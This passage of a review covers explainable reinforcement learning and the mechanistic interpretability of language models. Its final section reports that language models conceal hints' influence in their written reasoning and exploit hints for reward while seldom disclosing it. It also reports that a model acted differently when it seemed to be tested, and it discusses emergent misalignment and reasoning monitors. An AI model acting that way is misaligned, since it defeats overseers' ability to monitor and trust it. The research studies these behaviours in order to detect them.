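$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

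If the agent always takes the action it values most, this is the quantity VIPER uses as a weight. A car approaching its motorway exit is in an important state, because missing the exit means a long detour.

HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary that holds a fixed number of states as the agent plays. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, the program replaces the old state with the new one and also saves the states just before and after it. This can fill the summary with near-identical scenes, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. A less important scene can then stay in the summary if it differs from the rest.

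The measure can rate a state as important even when the choice between the sensible actions hardly matters. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −50, the state gets an importance of 60, and the clip will merely show the agent avoiding a very bad action. A related approach looks for "critical states", where one action is much better than the others. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019), people who had seen an agent's critical states then trusted it to an appropriate degree. Sequeira and Gervasio argue that differences in value shouldn't be the only criterion, and add others.

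A more serious problem is that the values come from the agent being explained. The Ms. Pac-Man agents mentioned earlier largely ignored ghosts because they received no penalty for being caught. An approaching ghost would barely change such an agent's action values, so HIGHLIGHTS would tend to leave out the scenes that someone deciding whether to rely on the agent most needs to see.

Summaries can also make a poor agent look like a good one. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may agree on which states are important and act alike in them, for example when reaching the goal or escaping an obvious danger. It proposes comparing two agents by showing the states where they disagree.

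Even a well-chosen clip does not show why the agent acted as it did, so viewers have to infer the reasons. Experienced researchers who watched the Pong agent wrongly concluded that it was luring its opponent out of position. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) addresses this by combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars. *From Actions to Words* proposes written summaries and uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study.

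### Answering "why" and "why not" from a causal graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2019) presents a system that answers questions about an agent's actions in words. Tim Miller, one of the researchers, had stressed contrastive questions in his earlier review of the psychology of explanation. The agent played a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables.

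A person first draws a graph of how the variables affect one another, in which each arrow is tied to an action. For instance, supply depots and barracks increase the size of the army only when the agent trains soldiers. A larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings, which earns the agent its reward. While the agent learns to play, the system uses its recorded experience to fit an equation to each arrow, to estimate how much one variable changes another.

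To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the system starts at the variable the action changes and follows the arrows to the reward. If the chain is long, it reports only the beginning and the end. Here it answers that the agent built the depot to have more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

"Why not build barracks?" takes more work:

1. The system finds the chain of variables for the action the agent took, with their current values.
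2. It uses the equations to estimate the values under which building barracks would have been the best choice.
3. It compares the two sets of values and mentions only what differs.

In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent had one supply depot and would have needed three before barracks became the better choice. All other values were the same, so the answer includes only the depots.

They tested the system on 120 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, split into four equal groups. Everyone watched clips of the game. One group got no explanations, one got simpler explanations naming a relevant variable, and two got causal explanations, one from the basic graph and the other from a more detailed one. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

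The group with basic causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, compared with 8.97 for the simpler explanations (p = 0.034) and 8.53 for none (p = 0.006). Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people without explanations had learned very little from watching. The group with explanations from the more detailed graph averaged 10.20, not significantly better than either baseline. Participants also rated the basic causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the simpler ones. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case the lack of an effect would be a good sign.

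This is some of the better evidence that an explanation can help people anticipate an agent, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations were faithful. The answer to a "why" question depends on the graph, the current state and the action, but not on how the network chose the action. Two agents that built a depot in the same situation would get the same explanation, even if one had a strategy and the other had memorised a sequence of moves. The graph describes how the game works, and the explanations are based on the assumption that the agent acts accordingly.

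Madumal and colleagues tested whether their equations could predict what an agent would do next. The predictions were right up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot. In three other test problems, the best result was between 69% and 75%. Krajna and colleagues regard this accuracy as poor and criticise the need to draw the graph by hand.

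Later methods try to learn the causal graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns it without an expert, though somebody must still divide the environment into variables. *CausalXRL*, a system Zhang, Mueller and Papenhausen presented in 2026, derives one graph for an agent's overall behaviour in a small strategy game and others for particular situations. A user can then ask, for example, how building more barracks would affect the number of heavily armed enemies.

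### What counts as a different state

A counterfactual search to explain a refused loan measures how near two applications are by how much their entries differ. That measure can fail for an agent, because an agent reaches a state by acting. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall may differ by one unit in one coordinate, yet a robot may need forty moves to get from one to the other.

Gajcin and Dusparic therefore argue that a counterfactual for an agent should take into account whether, and how easily, the agent could get from one state to the other. In their grid with the keys and locks, swapping a blue key for a red one changes only one entry in the description of the state, but to bring about that change the agent would have had to take a different route from the start, perhaps over the ice. Some altered states couldn't occur at all. They also point out that a counterfactual can vary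 the agent's goal or its balance between speed and risk, either of which might have led it to act differently.

A real system also has to choose among the counterfactuals it finds. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* illustrates the problem with an example from philosophy. Flowers that died from lack of water would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people consider only the gardener relevant. No program can yet make that judgement reliably for an arbitrary agent.

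XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes CAMEL, a system that the Charles River Analytics team built to explain agents in StarCraft II. The researchers record several hundred episodes and describe each situation in terms that a player would use, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. They then train a separate model to predict the agent's action from these descriptions. To explain an action, CAMEL searches for changes to the description that would change the prediction. One such explanation is that the agent would have moved to a certain location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half of the screen.

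The team reports that the model correctly predicted over 99% of the agent's actions on new data from situations that came up in play. A counterfactual concerns a situation that did not come up, so the model's prediction may not match what the agent would do. The team's own experience with Amidar had shown how erratically an agent can behave when someone changes one thing.

### Working with an agent that has planted faults

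The team's main user study tested whether such explanations help people work with an agent. Participants, who had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, defended a base against waves of enemies and could hand some of their soldiers over to the agent at any time. The researchers had sabotaged the agent so that it performed badly in about a third of the waves. One fault made it stop attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the number of soldiers was odd.

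The researchers measured performance when participants played alone, when they had the agent but no explanations, and after they had studied CAMEL's explanations of recorded games. Participants understood the agent better and performed better after studying the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of improvement without them. Participants learned when to use the agent and when not to. Some also learned to prevent its failures, for example by moving their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left.

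DARPA had hoped for this kind of result, since participants got better at telling good behaviour from bad instead of just accepting more of what the agent did. The paper leaves the full findings to another publication and doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. The task was also unusually favourable to explanation, because each planted fault was a definite rule that an explanation could reveal. An agent that has merely memorised its moves may fail for no reason that can be stated so briefly.

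Participants also needed a lot of help understanding the explanations. An experimenter guided them through the display and had them read explanations aloud and interpret them. Even so, some people rejected correct explanations because no human player would fail in the way described. Others credited the agent with elaborate tactics when it was only attacking the nearest enemy.

In a separate experiment, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) showed users how well an agent was likely to do in the current game and in similar ones. Trust and acceptance rose significantly, but this finding is less useful than the one about sabotaged agents, because the agent may not have deserved the extra trust.

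### Looking for plans inside the network

Most of these methods describe an agent's future from outside, by forecasting its rewards, simulating its environment or fitting another model to its actions. They do not show whether the agent's own network represents future events. A model-free agent, which is trained without a model of its environment, might do well by only reacting to the current state.

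Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve, and good players have to plan ahead.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect concepts related to planning in the activity of the network's units. One such concept is the direction in which the agent will later push a box off a given square. The technique resembles TCAV, which finds a direction in an image network's activity that corresponds to a concept such as "striped". The researchers then tracked how plans formed inside the network.

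A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network, which might not use it. So Bush and colleagues also altered the internal activity that represented a plan, and found that the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. Atrey and colleagues had found that claims based on saliency maps were rarely tested in this way.

Two further findings support the idea that the agent plans. First, the plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to play better when given extra computation before a move. A purely reactive agent should gain little from extra computation. Second, the planning procedure resembled bidirectional search, which works forwards and backwards at once, and the agent searched along many paths in parallel.

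For the Sokoban agent, unlike the agent that memorised its way through Amidar, an explanation such as "it went round the box in order to push it left later" could be a true statement about what the network computes. But the researchers had to know which concepts to look for, which was fairly easy in Sokoban because the rules are simple and a plan for a box is easy to describe. They also studied only one kind of network in one game. An engineer who wanted to use probes to explain why a warehouse robot took a detour would first have to work out what a plan looks like in a warehouse and collect examples of it.

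## How reinforcement learning explanation became a subfield

Most of the methods in the previous section date from 2018 or later, and several of their papers have the phrase "explainable reinforcement learning" (XRL) in their titles. A research topic usually counts as a subfield once it has a name, surveys, agreed categories, shared tests, meetings and a recognised set of problems. XRL acquired most of these between 2017 and 2024, although its researchers still don't agree on the categories. About a decade earlier, people were already asking why a computed policy selects one action over another.

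### Explaining policies before deep reinforcement learning

Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a program for training power-plant operators. A planner had calculated the best action for each state of the plant from a Markov decision process (MDP), so the program's policy was not learned by trial. When a trainee made a mistake, the program gave the right action and a reason for it. At first an expert wrote the reasons by hand. For example, the reason for closing the feed-water valve was that the plant was generating no power.

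In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues report a test with ten people in two groups. After training, the group given explanations handled similar emergencies significantly better without the program's help. But collecting explanations from an expert took a long time, so the researchers looked for a way to generate them.

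Every explanation the expert wrote was based on one variable, such as power generation or drum pressure. The program therefore looks for the variable with the largest effect on the expected return $V$:

$$\text{relevance}_s(X) = \max_{s'} V(s') - \min_{s'} V(s')$$

Here $s'$ runs over the states that match the current state $s$ in everything except possibly $X$. Suppose changing only generation could move the expected return from 20 to 90, while changing only drum pressure could move it from 35 to 50. Generation then has a relevance of 70 and drum pressure 15, so the explanation is about generation. If two variables tie, the program picks the one whose changes would more often alter the recommended action.

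The program chose the same variable as the expert in all ten test cases, which shows that its choices made sense to an expert. The researchers had not yet tested whether trainees learned anything from the automatic explanations. The method resembles the one Zeiler and Fergus used five years later, when they covered parts of photographs with a grey square. Like a saliency map, it shows what matters now but not what will happen next.

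Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, did explain actions by their consequences. Their main example was an MDP that advised students at the University of Waterloo in Canada on which courses to take. They considered traces like MYCIN's unworkable for an MDP, because the calculation behind a policy is too complex to show directly. Instead they divided the expected return among the states to which the policy leads:

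$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda(s)\, r(s, \pi(s))$$

where $\lambda(s)$ is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit state $s$. At the fork from the earlier sections, $\lambda$ is 0.9 for the hazard and 0.81 for the prize. The sum is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.3, as before.

An explanation is sufficient if the terms it mentions are enough to show that the action is the best one, even when every omitted term takes its worst possible value. It is minimal if it uses as few terms as possible. Suppose a student gains 10 points for finishing her electives, 5 for covering the required subject areas, and nothing otherwise. The recommended courses give her a 0.9 chance of the first and a 0.8 chance of the second, so they are worth 9 + 4 = 13. If the next best choice is worth 8, the program only has to mention the electives, because 9 is more than 8 even if the subject areas add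 nothing. If the next best choice is worth 11, it has to mention both.

The explanations were usually short. The second example, a system that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, had 19 possible terms, but no explanation needed more than six in 382 randomly generated situations.

Khan and colleagues asked 37 students to judge three of the course explanations each, for 111 judgements in total. In 71% of them, the student said the explanation provided extra information that helped with the decision. Students initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations and changed their minds about nine of those after reading the explanation. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how often students would have changed their minds without an explanation. It's also unclear whether they were right to change them.

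The students also kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. Khan and colleagues extended the system to answer that question, eight years before Miller told AI researchers in a review that why-questions are contrastive.

Both projects needed a complete model of the environment and variables with meaningful names. The Waterloo researchers could estimate their transition probabilities from the records of 14,000 students. An agent that learns Atari games from pixels has neither a model nor named variables, so researchers couldn't simply apply these methods to deep RL. The minimal sufficient explanation returned in 2019, however, when Juozapaitis and colleagues used the same name and a similar test to reduce the number of reward bars in their explanations.

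### Planning, robots and agents

Neither project belonged to a field called XRL. Both groups took part in workshops on "explanation-aware computing" in 2007 and 2008, and Khan and colleagues published their full paper at a conference on automated planning. Planning researchers later developed their own branch of the subject, called "explainable planning". Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni proposed an agenda for it in 2017, and the planning conference held a workshop under that name in 2018. Researchers working on autonomous agents started a similar workshop in 2019.

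Surveys of XRL usually leave out most of this work, partly because of their search methods. Bekkemoen's search would have missed Khan and colleagues' paper even if it had covered 2009, because the abstract mentions policies of Markov decision processes but neither "reinforcement learning" nor "XRL".

The surveys also deliberately limit their scope. Bekkemoen treats explainable robots as a related field. Milani and colleagues include only single-agent work with explainability or interpretability as a stated goal. Some robotics work still qualifies, such as a method for explaining robots' policies that Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017.

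The separation between explainable planning and explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is partly justified, because a planner can usually calculate what each action leads to and many RL agents can't. But a person who asks a robot why it took a detour doesn't care how it got its policy, and a count of XRL papers leaves out many of the attempts to answer such questions.

### Ten reviews in under three years

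Few studies of explainable reinforcement learning existed before 2017, when Bekkemoen's search begins, but their number grew quickly afterwards. Bekkemoen found 121 relevant studies in October 2021 and had 183 after repeating the search nine months later.

Puiutta and Veith published the first survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, in May 2020. They wrote that they knew of no earlier overview, and classified 15 methods, 12 of them post hoc. Later that year, Heuillet and colleagues called explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) a "relatively new subfield" in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Two more surveys followed in 2022, one by Milani and colleagues in February and *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by Qing, Liu and colleagues in November.

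| Survey | Studies covered | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | 15 | Interpretable by design or post hoc; global or local |
| *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 19 | Transparent algorithms; post hoc explanation |
| Milani and colleagues | 49 | Input features; training and environment; long-term policy |
| Qing and colleagues | – | Agent model; reward; state; task |
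| Bekkemoen | 189 | Interpretable agents; explanation built in before training; post hoc |
| Saulières | over 250 | The policy; a sequence of actions; a single action |

Bekkemoen lists ten earlier reviews, a lot for a literature of 189 studies. Most covered only a fraction of it. The reviews whose studies Bekkemoen could count included between 15 and 119 each.

The increase from 189 papers to over 250 is partly due to broader inclusion criteria. Saulières included papers up to 2024 and, unlike Bekkemoen, accepted some whose main aim was not to explain agents. Saulières's survey includes 20 papers on hierarchical policies, which divide a task into subtasks. Twelve of them focus on interpretability, and the other eight are mainly about improving agents' performance.

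### Where the surveys put the same method

Saulières writes that XRL researchers have reached no consensus on how to classify their work. Reward decomposition, the method behind the reward bars, is an example. Puiutta and Veith call it post hoc and global. Both labels are odd, because the designers have to divide the reward before training and each chart compares actions in one state. Milani and colleagues list it under the training process and the environment because it explains actions in terms of rewards. Saulières lists it under explanations of a single action.

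Researchers also disagree about how to classify decision trees trained to imitate a network, such as VIPER's. Milani and colleagues group them with explanations based on input features, because a tree shows which features led to an action. Saulières classifies them as explanations of the whole policy, arguing that the tree is the main result and the reason for any one action follows from it.

Qing and colleagues argue that Milani and colleagues' categories overlap, since a policy written as a short program, for example, explains both single actions and long-term behaviour. They also argue that Puiutta and Veith's scheme, which comes from general XAI, leaves out rewards and policies. Bekkemoen's objection to such broad categories is more practical. Copying an agent into a decision tree and summarising it in video clips both give global explanations, but only the tree can show why the agent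 took a particular action.

Much of this disagreement is harmless. The schemes classify methods by when the explanation is made, which part of reinforcement learning it draws on, or what it is about, so a method can have a place in all of them. The disagreement about reward decomposition matters more because it affects what researchers should test. They should test whether people understand a particular choice if the bars explain only that choice, but whether people can predict what the agent does next if the bars explain the agent as a whole. The Oregon State students mostly couldn't make that prediction after seeing the bars.

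Saulières's scheme is probably the most useful for someone with a question, because it starts with what they want explained. Bekkemoen also marks whether each group of methods explains an action's consequences, which Saulières's scheme doesn't do at its top level. Interpretable agents don't explain consequences on their own, because a policy needs only the current state to choose an action. For example, people can read all six rules that a robot follows and still not know where it is going.

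### A shared test

The surveys agree more on what the subfield lacks. In 2022 Milani and colleagues called for standard benchmarks, and Qing and colleagues complained that XRL had no standard definitions or evaluation methods.

In *XRL-Bench* (2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues at the Chinese games company NetEase introduced what they describe as the first unified benchmark for XRL. It includes trained agents for six games, among them Pong, Lunar Lander and a NetEase basketball game whose state consists of 520 numbers. It also includes recordings of the agents' play, with between 3,776 and 219,392 pairs of states and actions per game. Researchers who use the benchmark can do less of the training that had kept outsiders from studying such agents.

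XRL-Bench covers only methods that score the features of a state. For states given as lists of numbers, it includes seven:

- Four come from research on supervised models: LIME, integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP.
- Two are saliency methods for agents, one of them Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method.
- The seventh, TabularSHAP, is Xiong and colleagues' own. It trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then calculates SHAP values for the trees, so its scores describe a copy of the agent.

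The benchmark has five measures. Two replace features with a fixed value, such as zero, and check whether the agent's action changes. The action should change often if the explanation rates those features as important and seldom if it rates them as unimportant. Two more measure how far the agent's output moves when the features are altered. The last checks that a small change in the state doesn't produce a very different explanation.

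Zero isn't always a neutral value. In Lunar Lander, a horizontal position of zero means the spacecraft is directly above the landing pad, so a test that sets the position to zero gives the agent false information instead of hiding the position from it.

A larger limitation is that all five measures assess one state at a time, so a method could score well without revealing anything about the later rewards behind an action. The benchmark also leaves out tests with people, which Xiong and colleagues argue are expensive and can favour explanations because they are persuasive. That is a fair reason to measure faithfulness separately, but a good score doesn't show whether anyone understands the agent better.

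Reinforcement learning explanation was slower to get its own meetings, separate from the rest of XAI. Juozapaitis and colleagues presented reward decomposition at a general XAI workshop in 2019. In 2024 the first Reinforcement Learning Conference hosted a workshop on interpretable policies.

### How recent the subfield is

The dates support the common description of XRL as new. The name was in use by 2017, the first survey appeared in 2020, and XRL-Bench followed in 2024. Of the 89 entries in Saulières's table of interpretable policies, only eight date from before 2017, the oldest from 2001. However, Saulières's survey draws on earlier reviews that focused mostly on recent work, so older papers were less likely to be included.

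Researchers worked on these questions before the subfield had a name. Johnson's simulated pilot explained its decisions in 1994, and the Army's training game answered questions about its soldiers in 2004. By 2009, researchers could explain a computed policy by identifying the variable that mattered most and the states the policy would lead to. Deep reinforcement learning made those future states harder to identify. Khan and colleagues could calculate from their model how often a policy would reach each outcome, but Ruggeri and colleagues, who broke an agent's forecast down by time step in 2025, had to train an additional predictor to estimate what the agent would encounter.

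## Language models and the rise of mechanistic interpretability

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each word (strictly, each piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the words before it. This is close to supervised learning, except that nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the right answers. In the second, called post-training, developers adjust the network, partly by reinforcement learning. The network writes replies, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

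The result belongs to both halves of the field. If $x$ is the user's message, the probability that the model writes the reply $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the output of a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose categories are the possible next words. But $\pi$ is also a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. The reward often comes only when the reply is complete. Unlike the earlier formula for an agent's episode, this one needs no transition probabilities, because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen word.

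Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that she wants to borrow £20,000 to open a café, and it calls this a wonderful idea. It may have learned in pretraining that people tend to greet such news with encouragement, or raters may have given flattering replies higher scores during post-training. A saliency map could highlight "open a café" in both cases. A developer, unlike the customer, could run the model from before post-training on the same message. If that model encouraged the customer in 40% of its replies and the finished model does so in 80%, post-training accounts for the increase. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute such flattery mainly to post-training.

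Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Researchers have scaled influence functions to models with billions of parameters, so they can estimate which documents affected a reply. But in reinforcement learning, much of the training text is the model's own earlier attempts, and a full explanation has to include the scores those attempts received.

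### A separate community

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the computations that a trained network's internal components carry out. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. The articles were about image networks and described "circuits", groups of connected units that together do a recognisable job. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which were then the dominant way of explaining image networks but faced growing criticism, some of it based on Adebayo's tests.

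Several of the researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. They compared their work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. One of their early findings explains how a language model continues "ABABA" with "B". Components called induction heads find an earlier "A" and pick out what came after it.

Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of neural networks for years. For example, they had trained probes to find grammatical information in a network's activity and identified single units that responded to sentiment. A workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018, and the field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

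The newcomers mostly didn't know this work. Many came to the field from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding it might reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. When they began submitting papers to academic conferences, language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools.

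Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research on a network's internals
- anything by members of the new community
- all interpretability research, particularly on language models

The last meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" spread partly because the new community had money, students and energy, and established researchers adopted its label. The original contrast with saliency maps also weakened as some of the community returned to gradient-based attribution.

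Later accounts differ on how far the two groups have merged. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics had not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". In their survey, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, describe once-scattered communities as increasingly converging under the term, and they include older work in its history, such as Zeiler and Fergus's visualisations of image networks. A commenter on the forum post *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* cited the posters at a 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop as evidence that people now apply the name to simple probes.

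Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition in their survey, under which mechanistic work must examine a network's internals and intervene on them to establish causes. That excludes LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, which show which inputs matter but not how the network gets from them to the output. Mechanistic explanations are also meant for different readers. DARPA wanted explanations for people who rely on a system's output, whereas a circuit diagram is mainly useful to people who study or build networks.

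### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply label the units one by one. A popular hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction across many units. A sparse autoencoder tries to find those directions. The procedure is roughly as follows:

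1. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the activity $h$ of the units at one layer after every word.
2. An encoder, a small network, turns each recording into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, to rebuild the original activity.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder so that the copy is accurate and few features are active at once.
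5. People or another language model read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "legal terms".
6. Researchers switch the feature off or turn it up, and check whether the model's output changes as the name suggests.

In the standard version, step 4 minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features.

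For example, a layer with two units might have activity (3, 4), and three possible features might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activity exactly from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. But the calculation doesn't show whether the network itself uses one feature here or two.

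With TCAV, the user has to choose a concept such as "striped" in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces its features first and people name them afterwards, so it can reveal features nobody thought to look for.

Features of this kind have had some success as warning signs. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have found internal features associated with this change, and that these features sometimes revealed it before behavioural tests did. Because the features only sometimes give a warning, they can't establish that a model is safe, but they can help developers decide what to investigate.

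### Testing the features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find features that are really there. They made artificial activity by combining 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, a few features were common and most were rare. Four leading designs reproduced the activity fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty term, recovered 43%.

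The researchers then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They trained sparse autoencoders with one part fixed at random values, or held close to them, and compared these with fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well people or programs can interpret the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
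| How precisely the features can be used to edit the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This resembles Adebayo and colleagues' test of saliency maps, but it is less damning. They randomised the network under study, whereas here both the language model and the rest of the autoencoder were trained. One of the baselines also let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. As Korznikov and colleagues also conclude, the results mainly count against the usual tests, since a method can pass them without having found the network's own features.

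Barez and colleagues add that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. They also point out that a sparse autoencoder is a second model fitted to the language model, so a search of its features may miss deception in the language model itself. Rudin raised much the same objection to surrogate models in 2018.

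### When a model writes out its reasoning

A language model can also produce its own explanation. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language, before they answer. Barez and colleagues see self-explanation by language models as a continuation of what MYCIN attempted. But unlike MYCIN, which could display the rule it had applied, a language model has no such rule to display and generates its reasoning the same way it generates any other text.

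The written reasoning steps are part of the model's input when it writes its answer, but the answer may not depend on them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the answer often stayed the same.

A common test of faithfulness uses hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, for example a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark:

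$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switched answers where the reasoning admits the hint's influence}}{\text{all answers that switched because of the hint}}$$

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this share better than model size did.

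Earlier tests by Anthropic researchers, which Young cites, found lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the difference may come from the scoring. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, two of the methods agreed barely more than expected by chance.

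Reinforcement learning could plausibly make reasoning less faithful. If training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning steps need to be useful but don't need to be true. In one experiment that Young describes, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints to get a reward, and they disclosed this less than 2% of the time. But *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models, and suggests that rewards based on fixed rules may encourage this. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

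*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a position paper by Barez, Wu and others, argues that written reasoning does not amount to an explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The reply has some force, because the hint test detects omissions, and every short explanation omits something. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan after reading that the manager dislikes the applicant, and its reasoning mentions only a late payment. The late payment may have mattered too, but the applicant and an auditor would still want to know about the manager's dislike.

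According to Young, other researchers argue that a model's written reasoning may reveal dangerous behaviour often enough to be worth monitoring, even if it doesn't match the computation exactly. For this purpose, the reasoning needs to expose misconduct but doesn't need to explain every answer.

### Successor, continuation or repetition

Barez and colleagues mostly present mechanistic interpretability as a continuation of older research. They trace sparse autoencoders to 1990s work on how the brain might represent images, and note that the dispute over whether attention explains a model's output resembled the earlier dispute over saliency maps.

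Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explainable AI, as they define it, but keep the study of network internals. They distinguish attempts to make decisions understandable to end users from attempts to find out how a model works. Developers and domain experts would continue the latter as a technical activity, while everyone else relied on certification. On this view, mechanistic interpretability could succeed XAI only if it no longer aimed to serve end users, XAI's original audience.

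There is also good evidence that the new field has repeated old mistakes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language researchers learned years earlier to compare probes with random baselines, after some probes seemed to extract more from random networks than from trained ones. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often judge interpretability methods by whether the results seem plausible, a complaint Doshi-Velez and Kim made about explanations in 2017. Barez and colleagues add that the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

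Exaggerated claims of progress are another familiar problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) criticises a 2023 statement in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed AI regulation, partly by falsely claiming that recent advances had solved the black-box problem.

The community disagrees about how much understanding it needs. Supporters of "ambitious" interpretability want a complete account of a network's algorithms, because a partial one could miss something dangerous. "Pragmatic" researchers look for whatever helps with a practical safety problem, even if it doesn't involve the network's internals. In a pragmatic study from 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it seemed to be under test. They weakened the internal signal associated with this and observed how the model then behaved, though they hadn't fully explained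 where the signal came from.

Explaining rewards is still a separate subject. No heading in Barez and colleagues' survey mentions rewards, policies or reinforcement learning, although they blame post-training for some of the worst behaviour. The closest of the six research programmes they describe is "interpretability across time", which covers how training produces a behaviour and how to predict or prevent it. That research could explain why the bank's chatbot learned to flatter the customer with the café, whereas finding a feature for flattery would show only that the finished model had learned it.
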